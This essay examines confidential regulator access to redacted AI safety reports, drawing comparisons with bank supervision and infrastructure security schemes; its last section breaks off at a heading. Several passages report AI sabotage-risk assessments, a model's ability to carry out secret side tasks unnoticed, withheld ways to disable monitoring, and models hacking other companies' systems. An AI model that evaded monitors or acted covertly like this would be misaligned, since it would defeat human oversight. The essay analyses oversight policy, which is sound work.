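# Confidential regulator access to withheld safety information as an alternative to public disclosure

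## What is withheld from the public and what a regulator could check

Confidential access lets a regulator see material that is withheld from the public. Governments have long used it to oversee banks and the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure. Lawmakers have recently begun to apply it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These companies publish documents about the dangers of their models and the precautions they take, but they often redact passages first. Under confidential access, an official may read the unredacted copy, and the public relies on that official's judgement.

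Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 is a typical redacted document. The company says there is a "very low but not negligible" risk that the model, acting on its own, would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. Part of the argument is that the model makes too many ordinary mistakes, such as getting dates wrong or deleting files by accident, to conceal a goal through many tests. A footnote at that point reads: "Some content redacted here for intellectual property protection."

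The footnote shows where text is missing and gives the company's stated reason for withholding it. Readers can also weigh the published reasoning before and after the gap. But they can't tell from the page how long the missing text is, whether it contains a measurement or a description, or whether it strengthens or weakens the argument.

Some gaps are much larger. From its *Risk Report* (2026), a company-wide assessment from the same month, Anthropic removed an entire appendix, including its title, citing "public safety considerations". In the August edition, it removed the whole account of one incident. Anthropic had asked a Claude model to review part of that edition and published its criticisms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude judged the missing incident among the most informative about the models' alignment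 (roughly, whether they pursue the aims their makers intend) and argued that the company could have published an abstracted version. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August edition mildly reassuring on the assumption that the hidden incidents resemble the published ones. Outside readers cannot check that assumption, and the report would not be reassuring if the hidden incidents were worse.

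### Reasons for withholding

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for handling severe risks, lists four grounds for redaction: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is explicitly not exhaustive. Developers also want to avoid looking bad, a motive that no policy lists. Most of these are much weaker reasons for withholding information from a regulator than from the public.

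One objection to public disclosure is that it could reveal trade secrets. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the share of computing power a company devotes to its internal models could expose its research strategy, or alert competitors to a new model well before release. A regulator does not compete with the company, so the objection applies to confidential access only to the extent that a competitor might get the material from the regulator, through theft or through an official who changes jobs.

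The case for keeping text from the public is stronger for security weaknesses. The blog rud.is (2026) reports that Anthropic described certain simple ways to disable its monitoring only in the unredacted copy of the August report, to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data. The concern about training data is peculiar to this industry, because a model that has read about its own monitor's blind spots might use them. A safety regulator needs to know about these weaknesses. Its files could become a list of unrepaired weaknesses, which is a reason to be careful about where and how officials read the material but a poor reason to deny them access. Much the same holds for test results that would help somebody build a weapon, although in that case an official may be able to judge the test from its design and outcome and leave the dangerous details to a few specialists.

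Privacy can justify redactions even in the regulator's copy. An official can usually assess a monitoring system without the names of the employees or customers whose conversations it scanned. Legal duties, such as export controls or contracts with third parties, may also limit what a developer can share, even with a regulator. Anthropic applies a roughly similar rule to the outside organisations that review its risk reports. It allows itself to redact their copies only to comply with legal prohibitions or preserve its legal rights, and not merely because the text is sensitive or might leak.

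Fear of panic has long been an accepted reason for withholding information in banking, because a rumour that a bank is weak can lead depositors to withdraw their money and so make the rumour true. AI developers have no depositors, and the nearest equivalent that Charnock and colleagues describe is a race between companies. News that one company has moved much of its computing power to internal research could push its rivals to do the same. Telling a regulator in confidence avoids both reactions.

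Fear of embarrassment affects what companies do, even though it is a bad reason to hide a safety problem from anyone. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish unfavourable findings may discourage a developer from looking for them. This is probably the best argument for confidential access, since a company that expects discretion has less to lose by examining itself honestly. Some reluctance will remain, however. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality limits the damage to a company's public reputation but does not stop the regulator from finding its practices inadequate.

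### Four choices for each piece of information

A developer can publish a fact, publish a summary of it, show it only to a regulator, or show it to nobody. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a similar range of options for research results: full publication, publication with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. His list does not include showing a result to nobody. Delay is a useful addition that can be combined with the other options, so that a regulator sees a document today and the public sees it in six months. Navaie would also require anyone who restricts a result to record who might misuse it, how much harm they could do, what milder precautions are feasible, which option applies, and when to reconsider. A public log would record that the restriction exists. Without such a procedure, he argues, an exception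 for dangerous information can become a cover for "selective opacity".

Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has shown withheld material to a regulator or to nobody. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had hacked into other companies' systems without its knowledge. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter that the company had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A follow-up letter from the office listed what Anthropic's answers had left out, including whether it had disclosed the events to any government body, so even members of Congress could not tell whether a regulator had seen the material.

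Charnock and colleagues make the most concrete attempt so far to sort particular facts. They cover models that developers use internally for sensitive work such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining core infrastructure. Outsiders often cannot test these models at all, so they depend on what the developer reports. The table shows how the paper would divide some of the main items.

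| Subject | Suitable for publication | Better shared in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to released models | The model family, after a short delay | The model family, straight away |
| Computing power used internally | A normalised or high-level figure | Detailed figures, such as processor-hours |
| Use | Kinds of task, such as coding or generating data | The exact pipelines, and how much autonomy the models have |
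| Safeguards | Methods of alignment training; a general account of monitoring | The set-up of particular monitors and filters |
| Internal rules | Summaries of governance and escalation procedures | Which employees have access; details of audits |

For companies unwilling to report everything, the authors list four items that they think bring large benefits with only small drawbacks: which worrying behaviours the developer watches for and how it plans to respond, how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews and how. They propose that developers report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days.

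The paper argues for its proposal but does not test it. Until the risks of disclosure are clearer, each developer would decide what to include in its public report and what to keep private. The paper acknowledges that outsiders can hardly verify a report without access to the models and the surrounding systems. It suggests that a written record still deters false statements, because officials can hold a company to it later. This deterrent works only if someone eventually finds out that a statement was false.

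### Three questions about a redacted passage

An official who obtains an unredacted copy can ask whether the redaction is justified, whether the hidden text supports the public claim, and whether the hidden text is true. Each question needs different evidence. Suppose a developer writes in its safety framework, the published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks, that "our safeguards blocked [redacted]% of attacks in [redacted] tests". The full copy shows that the redacted numbers are 97 and 34.

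The official can determine whether the redaction is justified by reading the withheld text and comparing it with other documents. The two numbers alone give an attacker almost nothing to work with, but a breakdown showing which kinds of attack got through would be more useful to one. Anthropic published in February that an AI monitor caught 91% of attacks in a set of 187 artificial examples, and the hypothetical developer could publish similar figures with no obvious harm.

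A rate of 97% in 34 tests means that the safeguards blocked 33 attacks and missed one. If the 34 were a random sample of the attacks the system will face, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 85% to 99.5%, so the result is compatible with safeguards that let through one attack in seven. The same 97% in 3,400 tests would narrow the interval to between 96.4% and 97.5%. If the developer had described its safeguards elsewhere as highly reliable, the official could tell that this test is weak evidence for that claim, but readers of the public version could not.

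The official cannot tell from the document whether its numbers are true. The official does not know who chose the attacks, or whether they resembled anything a determined attacker would try. Staff may have discarded runs that crashed, or counted an attack as blocked when the model only gave a useless answer. The safeguards tested may not be the ones now in use. The official could not resolve these questions even with an unredacted copy, because the evidence is in logs, test code, employees' memories, and the results of rerunning the tests.

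METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read the unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR counted five redactions, four labelled as intellectual property and one as public safety. It quibbled with two of the labels and thought Anthropic could have published some information from one passage with little harm to the company. But it concluded that disclosure in all five cases would have done the company some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

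METR learned more from information that was never in the document. It asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and in its private answers the company acknowledged methodological problems with a test of whether the model can carry out a secret side task unnoticed. The model is probably worse at this than the published score suggests, which is reassuring, but METR also became slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in the report's other experiments. An official who only compared the public and unredacted copies would have missed the problems with the test, because the redacted passages did not mention them.

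A developer can also be wrong without knowing it. Anthropic had searched its records for cases in which a model under test reached the internet, and had reported three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The August risk report also revealed, as thezvi recounts, that about 133 million exchanges involving some 50,000 contractors had run without the filters against biological weapons for almost a year, because the traffic carried a label meant for internal use. An official who read a complete and sincere description of those filters during that time would not have learned of the gap.

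### What a fair substitute for publication requires

Banking supervision is a relevant comparison because these checks require officials to review records more than once. Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who can see a firm's internal records and press for changes, whereas enforcement punishes breaches of rules after they happen. A supervisor can ask for the test logs and, if they show a problem, check three months later whether it is still there.

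Continuing access also creates risks of leaks and capture. A leak occurs when confidential material reaches people not entitled to it, whether through hacking, an official talking to a journalist, or a court ordering the regulator to hand over a file. Capture occurs when a regulator's decisions come to favour the interests of the firms it oversees. It rarely involves bribery, but can happen because officials depend on a firm for technical knowledge, hope to work there one day, and hear little from people with opposing interests. Secrecy could make capture worse, because outsiders cannot compare what the officials knew with what they did about it.

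When a developer publishes a document, anyone can read it, including rivals, academics and journalists who have their own reasons to find fault. A confidential regime replaces all these readers with a regulator. For this to be a fair exchange, the regulator needs a right to see the underlying records as well as the document, enough expertise to test them, the power to make the developer change course, and the means to keep the material secure.

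The regulator's right of access also has to be independent of the developer's opinion of its own redactions. Anthropic's policy automatically requires a full external review only when a risk report meets two conditions. The report must cover a model capable enough to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and it must be "significantly redacted", meaning that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The company's leaders and governing bodies decide whether a report meets that description. One of those bodies, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also require an external review, public or private, of any risk report. That may be enough for a voluntary scheme, but a regulator on the same terms would see an unredacted copy only when someone within the company's governance decided that a review was due.

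Finally, the regulator needs to tell the public what it found. METR reported how many passages Anthropic had removed, whether the reasons for removing them were sound, and whether the missing text affected METR's conclusions, without revealing the text. A regulator could do the same. Otherwise, the public couldn't tell whether it had reviewed the withheld information and was satisfied or had never looked at it.

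## How bank examiners see confidential records and keep them secret

US bank supervisors seldom tell the public what they found at a particular bank. They can read almost any record the bank holds. They grade its condition and press it to fix weaknesses, and their rules forbid the bank to reveal the grade. Three federal agencies do this work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises companies that own banks and the state-chartered banks that belong to its system.

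### An examination from start to finish

Federal law entitles examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to look into all of a national bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. They don't need a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing. State officials may inspect a national bank's books only in limited circumstances, as the OCC (2026) restates in a proposed rule.

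Examiners must visit a bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 if it is fairly small and in good condition, as most US banks are. Nearly 200 more banks may qualify for the longer interval under a September 2026 rule, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. Banks don't decide whether an examination is due, whereas Anthropic's policy on external reviews leaves that decision largely to the company.

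Some weeks before the visit, the examiner in charge sends the bank a request letter. It typically asks for board minutes, internal audit reports, lending policies, plans for raising cash in an emergency, and a list of loans with the bank's own grade for each. The bank can't black out commercially sensitive passages. It can even hand over its lawyers' advice with little risk, because a federal statute preserves the bank's legal privilege against everyone else.

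The examiners then choose which loan files to open. For a loan on an office building, they might compare the appraisal with current rents, check whether the borrower has been paying on time, and give the loan their own grade. If the bank has graded a loan as sound while half the building stands empty, they lower the grade and ask how many other loans have the same problem. An official following this routine at an AI developer would pick test runs from the logs instead of relying on the developer's summary of them.

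At the largest banks, a resident team of examiners stays all year. It receives many of the same risk reports as the bank's executives, meets regularly with those executives and the internal auditors, and carries out narrow reviews of subjects such as trading or computer security. The team can therefore notice a change within weeks, while a visiting team might learn of it a year later.

After the examination, the examiners discuss their conclusions with management, and the OCC sends a report of examination to the board of directors. The report includes a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for each of six subjects: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Bankers call the system CAMELS, after the initials. A seventh, composite rating covers the bank as a whole. No customer or investor ever sees it, but it can cost the bank a lot of money. If the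 imaginary bank gets a composite 3 because of its office loans, it will probably pay more for deposit insurance, see its examiners more often, and find it harder to get approval for a merger.

The report or an accompanying letter may also list "matters requiring attention", each describing a weakness and the correction examiners expect. The board responds with a plan and a completion date, and examiners later check whether the correction works. These matters are not enforceable orders, but banks usually act on them because failing to do so could lower their next rating or lead to a formal order.

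A bank that disagrees with its examiners can appeal. In February 2026 the FDIC replaced the committee that had heard such appeals with a separate Office of Supervisory Appeals. The change followed sharp criticism of the agency's supervision, including its examiners' behaviour (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FDIC Finalizes (Again) Its Independent Office of Supervisory Appeals*, 2026). An appeals office is particularly valuable when ratings are secret, because a bank can't dispute its rating publicly.

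If the imaginary bank keeps missing its deadlines, the OCC can first ask its board to sign an informal agreement, which normally stays confidential. It can then move to a formal order, which might require the bank to stop making office loans until it has raised capital. Breaching a formal order can lead to fines and the removal of executives, and in the worst cases the government can close the bank. The public usually finds out when there is a formal order. A draft consent order is secret, but the law requires publication once the bank and the OCC have both signed it. Outsiders therefore hear mostly about the disputes that private pressure failed to settle.

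In 2026 the FDIC and OCC narrowed the grounds on which examiners may criticise banks. An April rule, summarised in the FDIC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), bars them from criticising a bank over the danger that bad publicity will hurt it. Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026) reports that in August they told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back examiners may look. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* adds that the agencies wanted examiners to pay less attention to process and documentation. This approach would suit AI badly. When Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges without its biological-weapons filters, the failure was one of process, and an official who had to point to a material loss might have had no grounds to object.

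### Who owns the findings

Under the OCC's current rules, examination reports, supervisory letters and similar records, which lawyers call confidential supervisory information (CSI), are the agency's property, even when the copy is in the bank's own files. A bank may share CSI, where business requires, with its directors, employees, lawyers and auditors, and in some cases with consultants. It needs the OCC's approval to share it with almost anyone else. The FDIC's current rule is stricter. On its face, it lets a bank share CSI without approval only with its own personnel and a majority holding company, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDIC Proposes Substantial Overhaul of Confidential Information Regulations* (2026).

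Banks are forbidden to publish even good ratings, because doing so would reveal which banks had bad ones. If banks with a 1 could advertise it, customers would start to wonder about banks that said nothing. Banks with a 2 would then have a reason to publish too, and customers would soon assume that any bank still silent had a 4 or 5. A regulator of AI would face the same problem if it let developers announce favourable findings and keep quiet about the others.

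Rules on confidential supervisory information (CSI) cover the supervisor's opinion more than the underlying facts. Banks file detailed public accounts every quarter, and a listed bank must also tell investors about material problems. The OCC admits an "inherent tension" between its secrecy rules and securities law, and asks whether banks should be able to include some supervisory information in their regular reports to investors. A bank may have to disclose that its office loans are going bad but be barred from revealing that its examiners reached the same conclusion. AI developers file no comparable accounts, so a secrecy rule copied from banking would leave the public with much less information.

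The boundary is hard to draw when a bank's own documents discuss what examiners said. The OCC's August proposal would exclude from confidential supervisory information (CSI) records that a bank creates for its own business purposes and keeps in its possession, unless they respond to or summarise supervision. The bank's copy of a business plan would be unrestricted, while the OCC's copy would be CSI. In *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), Simpson Thacher welcomes this for simple cases but doubts that it settles the status of internal papers about compliance problems.

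The bank examination privilege helps keep confidential supervisory information (CSI) secret in court. If shareholders sue a bank and demand its examination reports, the agency can object, and the bank can't waive the privilege because it belongs to the agency. The privilege protects supervisors' opinions and recommendations more than plain facts, and a judge can override it. In a 1992 case, *In re Subpoena Served upon the Comptroller of the Currency*, the federal appeals court in Washington told judges to weigh factors such as the importance of the evidence, whether the litigant could find it elsewhere, and whether disclosure would make officials timid in future.

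The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, exempts material contained in or related to bank examination reports. Courts have read this exemption broadly. In *Consumers Union v. Heimann* (1978), an appeals court held that it covered examiners' findings about banks' compliance with truth-in-lending law, which a consumer group had requested. In 2014, a court concluded that the words "related to" cast "a wide net of non-disclosure". Since 2016, however, agencies can withhold a record only if they also foresee some harm from disclosure or a law forbids it.

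### Testing the two official reasons

The OCC says courts have recognised two purposes for the FOIA exemption, preventing bank runs and encouraging banks to cooperate with their supervisors. It expects careless disclosure to drive away a bank's customers and business partners, discourage examiners from giving frank criticism, and make banks wary of sharing information. The agency bases these claims on court decisions and its own experience as a supervisor, and doesn't measure the effects.

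The argument about runs is strongest for a weak bank with many large deposits. Federal insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most households have little reason to join a run, but businesses with millions in an account do. If they learned that examiners had given the bank a 4, many would move their money within a day, and a bank that had time to fix its problems might fail instead.

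However, officials have published bad news about named banks without causing a run. In May 2009, during a banking crisis, the Federal Reserve released stress-test results for the 19 largest US bank holding companies and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Investors were calmer afterwards. The government had promised capital to any of the 19 that couldn't raise it privately, so a small bank without such a promise might have fared worse. Secrecy also doesn't prevent every run. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 after the bank itself announced a loss.

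The rules also cover records that a fear of runs can't justify keeping secret. The OCC treats an examination report as CSI even after the bank has closed, when no depositors are left to withdraw money. Fear of runs also can't justify secrecy for the truth-in-lending findings, which had little to do with solvency. In these cases, the argument for secrecy must rest on candour between banks and examiners.

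A bank must give examiners its records whether or not it trusts them, and lying to an examiner is a crime, so confidentiality probably makes little difference to whether examiners get a loan file. But it may matter a great deal to whether an examiner writes "the chief executive doesn't understand this business" instead of something vaguer, or whether a risk manager mentions her doubts about the model behind the loan grades. Examiners can't demand those doubts if nobody has written them down. An AI regulator would depend on similar remarks from engineers, so candour is the better of the two reasons for adopting the banking model in a field that has no depositors.

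Candour does not require absolute secrecy, however. The FDIC has long approved many bank requests to share confidential supervisory information (CSI) with outsiders. It reports in *Disclosure of Information* (2026) that it has seen no threat to the information from sharing it with affiliates, meaning companies under common ownership with the bank. Affiliates are a small group of friendly recipients, so their record is little guide to what would happen if journalists could read the files.

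### The 2026 proposals

The FDIC published that document as a proposed rule in June 2026, its first major revision of these rules in about 30 years. The OCC followed in August. Both agencies want to let banks share CSI with more people without asking first. The table lists the main terms.

| Recipient or subject | FDIC proposal, June 2026 | OCC proposal, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | Allowed without a confidentiality agreement | The same |
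| Outside lawyers, auditors and contractors | Allowed with an agreement | Allowed with an agreement, if the firm is US-incorporated and accepts OCC oversight; the bank keeps a log |
| Senior executives not yet hired | After a job offer | From the interview stage, one candidate at a time per post, with the board's approval |
| Possible merger partners | Up to three in five years; no cap once the parties sign a deal | Up to three per transaction, during good-faith talks |
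| Non-profits and trade associations | No exception yet; the FDIC asks for views | Allowed for anonymised, pooled data or for advocacy |
| Parent companies passing CSI on | On the same terms as the bank | No exception yet; the OCC asks for views |
| Material at least 25 years old | The bank may release it unless the FDIC objects | The OCC would release it on a FOIA request unless an exemption applies and there is good cause to withhold it |

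The FDIC would let banks share confidential records only for a business purpose, and the OCC only if the disclosure helped supervision to work. Most recipients outside the bank's corporate group would have to sign a confidentiality agreement under US law. The agreement would limit what they may do with the material and which of their staff may see it, and would give the agency the right to sue them directly for a breach. The OCC's version would also require that recipients return or destroy the material when they have finished with it, and that the OCC be told of any violation.

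For requests outside the listed categories, the FDIC would apply a "good cause" test that it already uses internally. The test's eight factors include how the recipient intends to use the information, whether it is available elsewhere, and any risk to financial stability.

The OCC would also remove a reference to 18 U.S.C. 641, the federal law against stealing government property. The reference implies that a person who reveals CSI without permission could be prosecuted under that law. According to the OCC, this threat has discouraged banks from even asking for permission to share. The legal basis for such prosecutions has also weakened. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), a case about traders who profited from leaked plans of the federal Medicare agency, the Justice Department conceded that confidential government information typically counts as property only if it has economic value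 in the government's own hands. A supervisor's opinion of a bank may not have such value.

The OCC could still refer an extraordinary case to prosecutors, and it keeps its civil powers. Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* (2026) notes that trading on leaked CSI may still break securities law. Separate criminal laws still cover officials who reveal trade secrets or the names of a bank's borrowers. The FDIC's proposal has no equivalent change, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026).

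Comments on both proposals closed on 5 October 2026, after the FDIC's *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) gave the public five more weeks. Neither agency had issued a final rule by early December, so the existing restrictions still apply.

### Arguments over wider sharing

Associations of community banks and financial-technology firms had pressed the agencies for similar reform in January, in the American Fintech Council's *AFC and IBCA Letter on Confidential Supervisory Information Reform* (2026). Their members often work together, with the bank holding deposits while a technology company runs the app. If examiners find a fault in the app, the bank may need permission to show the finding to the company that has to fix it. The ICBA (2026), which represents community banks, describes the FDIC's proposal as a change it advocated.

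Mergers raise a similar problem, because a buyer that can't see the target's examination reports may take on weaknesses it can't fix. The OCC concedes that buyers' demand for this information creates an incentive to evade the rules. When people evade a ban, the agency doesn't know who has the material, which can be worse for security than permitting the transfer under a signed agreement.

The direct savings from the FDIC's proposal are small. The agency received about 2,900 requests to disclose confidential information over roughly ten years, and it estimates that the proposal would have made at least 655 of them unnecessary. It puts the saving for the whole industry at $19,807 a year or more. Delay is a stronger argument for the proposal, since approval can take up to two weeks on average and a bank may need outside help sooner. The OCC received only 102 requests related to CSI in 2025,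 but that count leaves out banks that were afraid to ask.

But each new recipient could leak the material, and the agencies would lose the chance to refuse a disclosure in advance. The FDIC expects little added risk because it already approves most disclosures of these kinds and routinely requires confidentiality agreements. The OCC is more worried about parent companies. It left them out of its proposal for now because it doesn't supervise them and would find it hard to check whether they were keeping to the terms.

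Wider sharing could also distort supervision. A large technology supplier might refuse to serve a small bank unless the bank handed over its examination reports. A buyer might make a merger depend on a better rating, putting pressure on examiners to give one. The OCC would therefore forbid merger partners to mention confidential supervisory information in their contracts and make them confirm that they will do their own research. It has no comparable safeguard yet against powerful suppliers, and asks the public whether its safeguards are enough.

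Some of the safeguards may discourage outside experts from working with banks. Under the OCC's proposal, a contractor that receives CSI would have to accept OCC regulation and enforcement as if the bank were doing the work itself. Simpson Thacher expects this to make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors. AI regulators could face the same problem if they wanted an independent evaluator such as METR to help a developer fix a fault that officials had found. The evaluator might decline the job if it had to accept government oversight to receive one report.

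The public would gain rather little from the OCC's proposal, though Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency, defends it partly as a way to improve public understanding of supervision (*OCC proposes new requirements for releasing confidential information*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Most of the new recipients have a commercial connection with the bank. A university could publish research from pooled CSI, but only from banks that chose to provide it, and those might be the banks with the best ratings or the loudest complaints. A trade association could use the data to argue for gentler supervision while its critics had no access to the same files. The OCC is also asking whether it should publish old ratings or matters requiring attention, perhaps in anonymised form. That would be fairer, since the banks would not choose what researchers saw.

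The 25-year limit would mainly serve historians. The OCC reasons that by then most of the people involved will have left and the criticisms will no longer apply. Both are probably true long before 25 years in banking, and even sooner in AI, where a model can be obsolete within a year or two.

### A European test based on harm

European law has a shorter period of secrecy and a different way of deciding what stays secret. Ewald Baumeister lost money with Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment firm that ran a pyramid scheme and became insolvent in 2005. He asked BaFin, the German financial supervisor, for documents from its files on the firm, including audit reports and internal memoranda. BaFin refused, citing its duty of professional secrecy, and a German court referred the dispute to the EU Court of Justice.

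In *BaFin v Baumeister* (2018), the Court held that information in a supervisor's file is not automatically confidential. The EU directive on investment firms protects information only if it is not already public and releasing it would be likely to harm the firm that supplied it, a third party, or the proper working of supervision. The authority must judge this at the time of the request, regardless of how the document was classified when the authority received it.

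The Court also presumed that business secrets at least five years old have normally lost their secrecy, unless the party that wants to protect them shows they are still essential to its commercial position or somebody else's. The presumption doesn't cover material that is confidential for other reasons, such as a supervisor's methods, which may remain useful to a dishonest firm for much longer.

Applied to AI, this approach would make some redacted passages of a report public sooner than others. The share of computing power that a developer spent on an old model would become public after a few years unless the developer could explain why a rival would still benefit from knowing it. A weakness in a monitoring system could stay secret for as long as attackers could use it, however old the report was. Once the developer had fixed the weakness everywhere, it would need a new reason to withhold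 the passage.

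## How infrastructure regulators obtain and protect security information

Bank examiners can demand almost any record and act on what they find. The powers of US agencies that oversee infrastructure vary much more. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) mostly asks companies to volunteer information about their weaknesses, and in return it promises not to use it to regulate them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate power grid, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, can demand information and punish companies based on what they learn.

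Each approach has a drawback. A company that fears punishment may answer only the question it was asked. Promising leniency may encourage it to talk more freely, but the official who learns of a dangerous fault may have no power to order a repair. The table lists the main terms.

| | Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (DHS) | Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (FERC) | Safeguards Information (NRC) |
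|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies it | Any infrastructure owner that chooses to | Energy companies, largely in required filings | Nuclear licensees, which must also protect their own copies |
| Who may read it | Trained officials and contractors with a security role and a need to know | FERC staff, and outsiders who show a need and sign a non-disclosure agreement | People with a need to know who pass a background check |
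| Main penalty for disclosure | For federal employees, up to a year in prison, a fine and dismissal | Discipline for staff; loss of access and possible legal action for outsiders | Civil fines, and up to two years in prison for a wilful breach |
| Use in enforcement | Only with consent, except in criminal cases | Yes | Yes |

### Volunteering weaknesses to Homeland Security

Congress created the category of Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) in 2002. Private companies own much of the country's infrastructure, and after the attacks of September 2001 officials wanted to know where it was vulnerable. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, now runs the PCII programme.

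Suppose a water company has a study showing that an intruder could shut down its pumps remotely. The company sends the study to CISA, states that it is doing so voluntarily and expects protection, and certifies that the contents are not customarily public. Protection begins when the study arrives, before anyone has checked whether it qualifies. If the programme manager later decides that the study doesn't qualify, the company can ask CISA to return or destroy it.

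The regulations in eCFR's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*, as of July 2026, treat a submission as voluntary if DHS did not use legal powers to compel it. According to CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone who reads the submission must work for a federal, state, local or tribal government, or for one of its contractors. They also need annual training, homeland security duties and a reason to see the particular document. Those outside the federal government must also sign a non-disclosure agreement.

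The study is exempt from FOIA and its state equivalents. Nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Agencies can't use it for any "collateral regulatory purpose" unless both the company and the programme manager agree in writing. For example, a state water inspector could use the study to help the company protect its pumps, but not to fine the company for leaving them exposed.

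There are exceptions for criminal investigations, Congress, congressional auditors and the DHS inspector general. CISA can also use submissions to warn other companies or the public if the warning conceals who supplied the information. A federal employee who knowingly discloses protected material without authority faces dismissal, up to a year in prison and a fine, which CISA says can reach $250,000. The criminal penalties don't cover state officials or contractors, so any punishment for them depends on other laws and the agreements they have signed.

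The statute protects the submission, but agencies may still use the same information if they obtain it independently (U.S. Code, 2024). Volunteering a document also does not satisfy a legal duty to file it elsewhere. An environmental regulator with its own powers could demand the pump study from the water company and act on it.

The Center for Effective Government, a watchdog group, feared that companies could still use PCII to keep information from other regulators. It complained that the regulations exclude material DHS itself had required, but do not clearly exclude material another agency had required. A company might label its pollution data as PCII and then object when the Environmental Protection Agency tried to use it. The statute's exception for independently obtained information answers much of this complaint. So does an archived DHS page, *Using & Disseminating PCII*, which explains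 that regulators can still use a state government's original records after the state has sent copies to DHS. In practice, though, a regulator has to know a document exists before it can demand it, and PCII rules hide even the submitting company's identity.

The status also has no end date. CISA can remove it only if the company asks or if the information was already customarily public when the company submitted it. The rule has no equivalent to the European presumption that business secrets lose their secrecy after five years. The basic rule dates from 2006, and CISA (2022) described the most recent amendment as editorial.

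### What the voluntary schemes collected

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme after nearly two years. According to GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006), the programme had received 289 submissions by January 2006. The programme office had accepted 266, rejected 14 and was still considering most of the rest. It had trained about 760 people to handle the material. DHS had not used any of the material to issue a public alert or warning.

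Legal protection had not persuaded many companies to submit information to DHS. DHS had not told them which information it needed or how it would use it. Companies worried that officials would release their submissions or later use the information against them. The law forbade both, but no court had yet upheld the protections. Companies also had no control over which federal officials saw a document once DHS had it.

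The promise of protection gave officials some information they would otherwise have missed. DHS cybersecurity staff told GAO that one submission was important to their investigation of a computer incident, and that the owner would have withheld it without the protection. A state had refused to share information about dams with the federal emergency agency until the programme could protect it. That information led to general advice on dam security, which the agency presented at a workshop. The National Security Agency also used PCII once, but the material didn't change its conclusions.

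These figures describe a new programme that was still operating under interim rules, so they are a poor guide to how much it collects today. DHS also sought information more actively, by sending advisers to offer owners a free security survey or vulnerability assessment. A 2012 GAO audit found that DHS had carried out about 2,800 of these. But DHS couldn't track how many were at the most important sites, because its list of sites and its list of surveys didn't match.

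Almost from the start, Congress had doubts about relying on companies to share information voluntarily. According to GAO, Congress used the conference report on DHS's 2005 budget to direct the department to study whether it should require companies to hand over existing information about their security and vulnerabilities.

Total submissions can be a misleading measure because they can rise while participation falls. This happened in a later scheme for sharing indicators of cyberattacks, such as the addresses of hostile computers. HSToday's *OIG: CISA Fails to Finalize Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Sharing* summarises an audit by the DHS inspector general, which found that the number of indicators rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. One company supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one, while the number of organisations taking part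 had fallen by 65% since 2020. A voluntary AI scheme could have the same weakness on a smaller scale. With only a handful of frontier developers, a regulator might receive thousands of pages from one developer and nothing from the developer with the worst problem.

The scheme depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. As codified in the U.S. Code, the act allows shared threat data to inform state and local rules on the security of information systems. Officials can therefore use a company's report when they write requirements for the whole industry, but they generally cannot use it to penalise that company for lawful conduct. Congress has renewed the act only for short periods since it lapsed in autumn 2025. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that three dozen business groups asked in November for a ten-year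 renewal before the act expired again in December.

### Compulsory filings about the power grid

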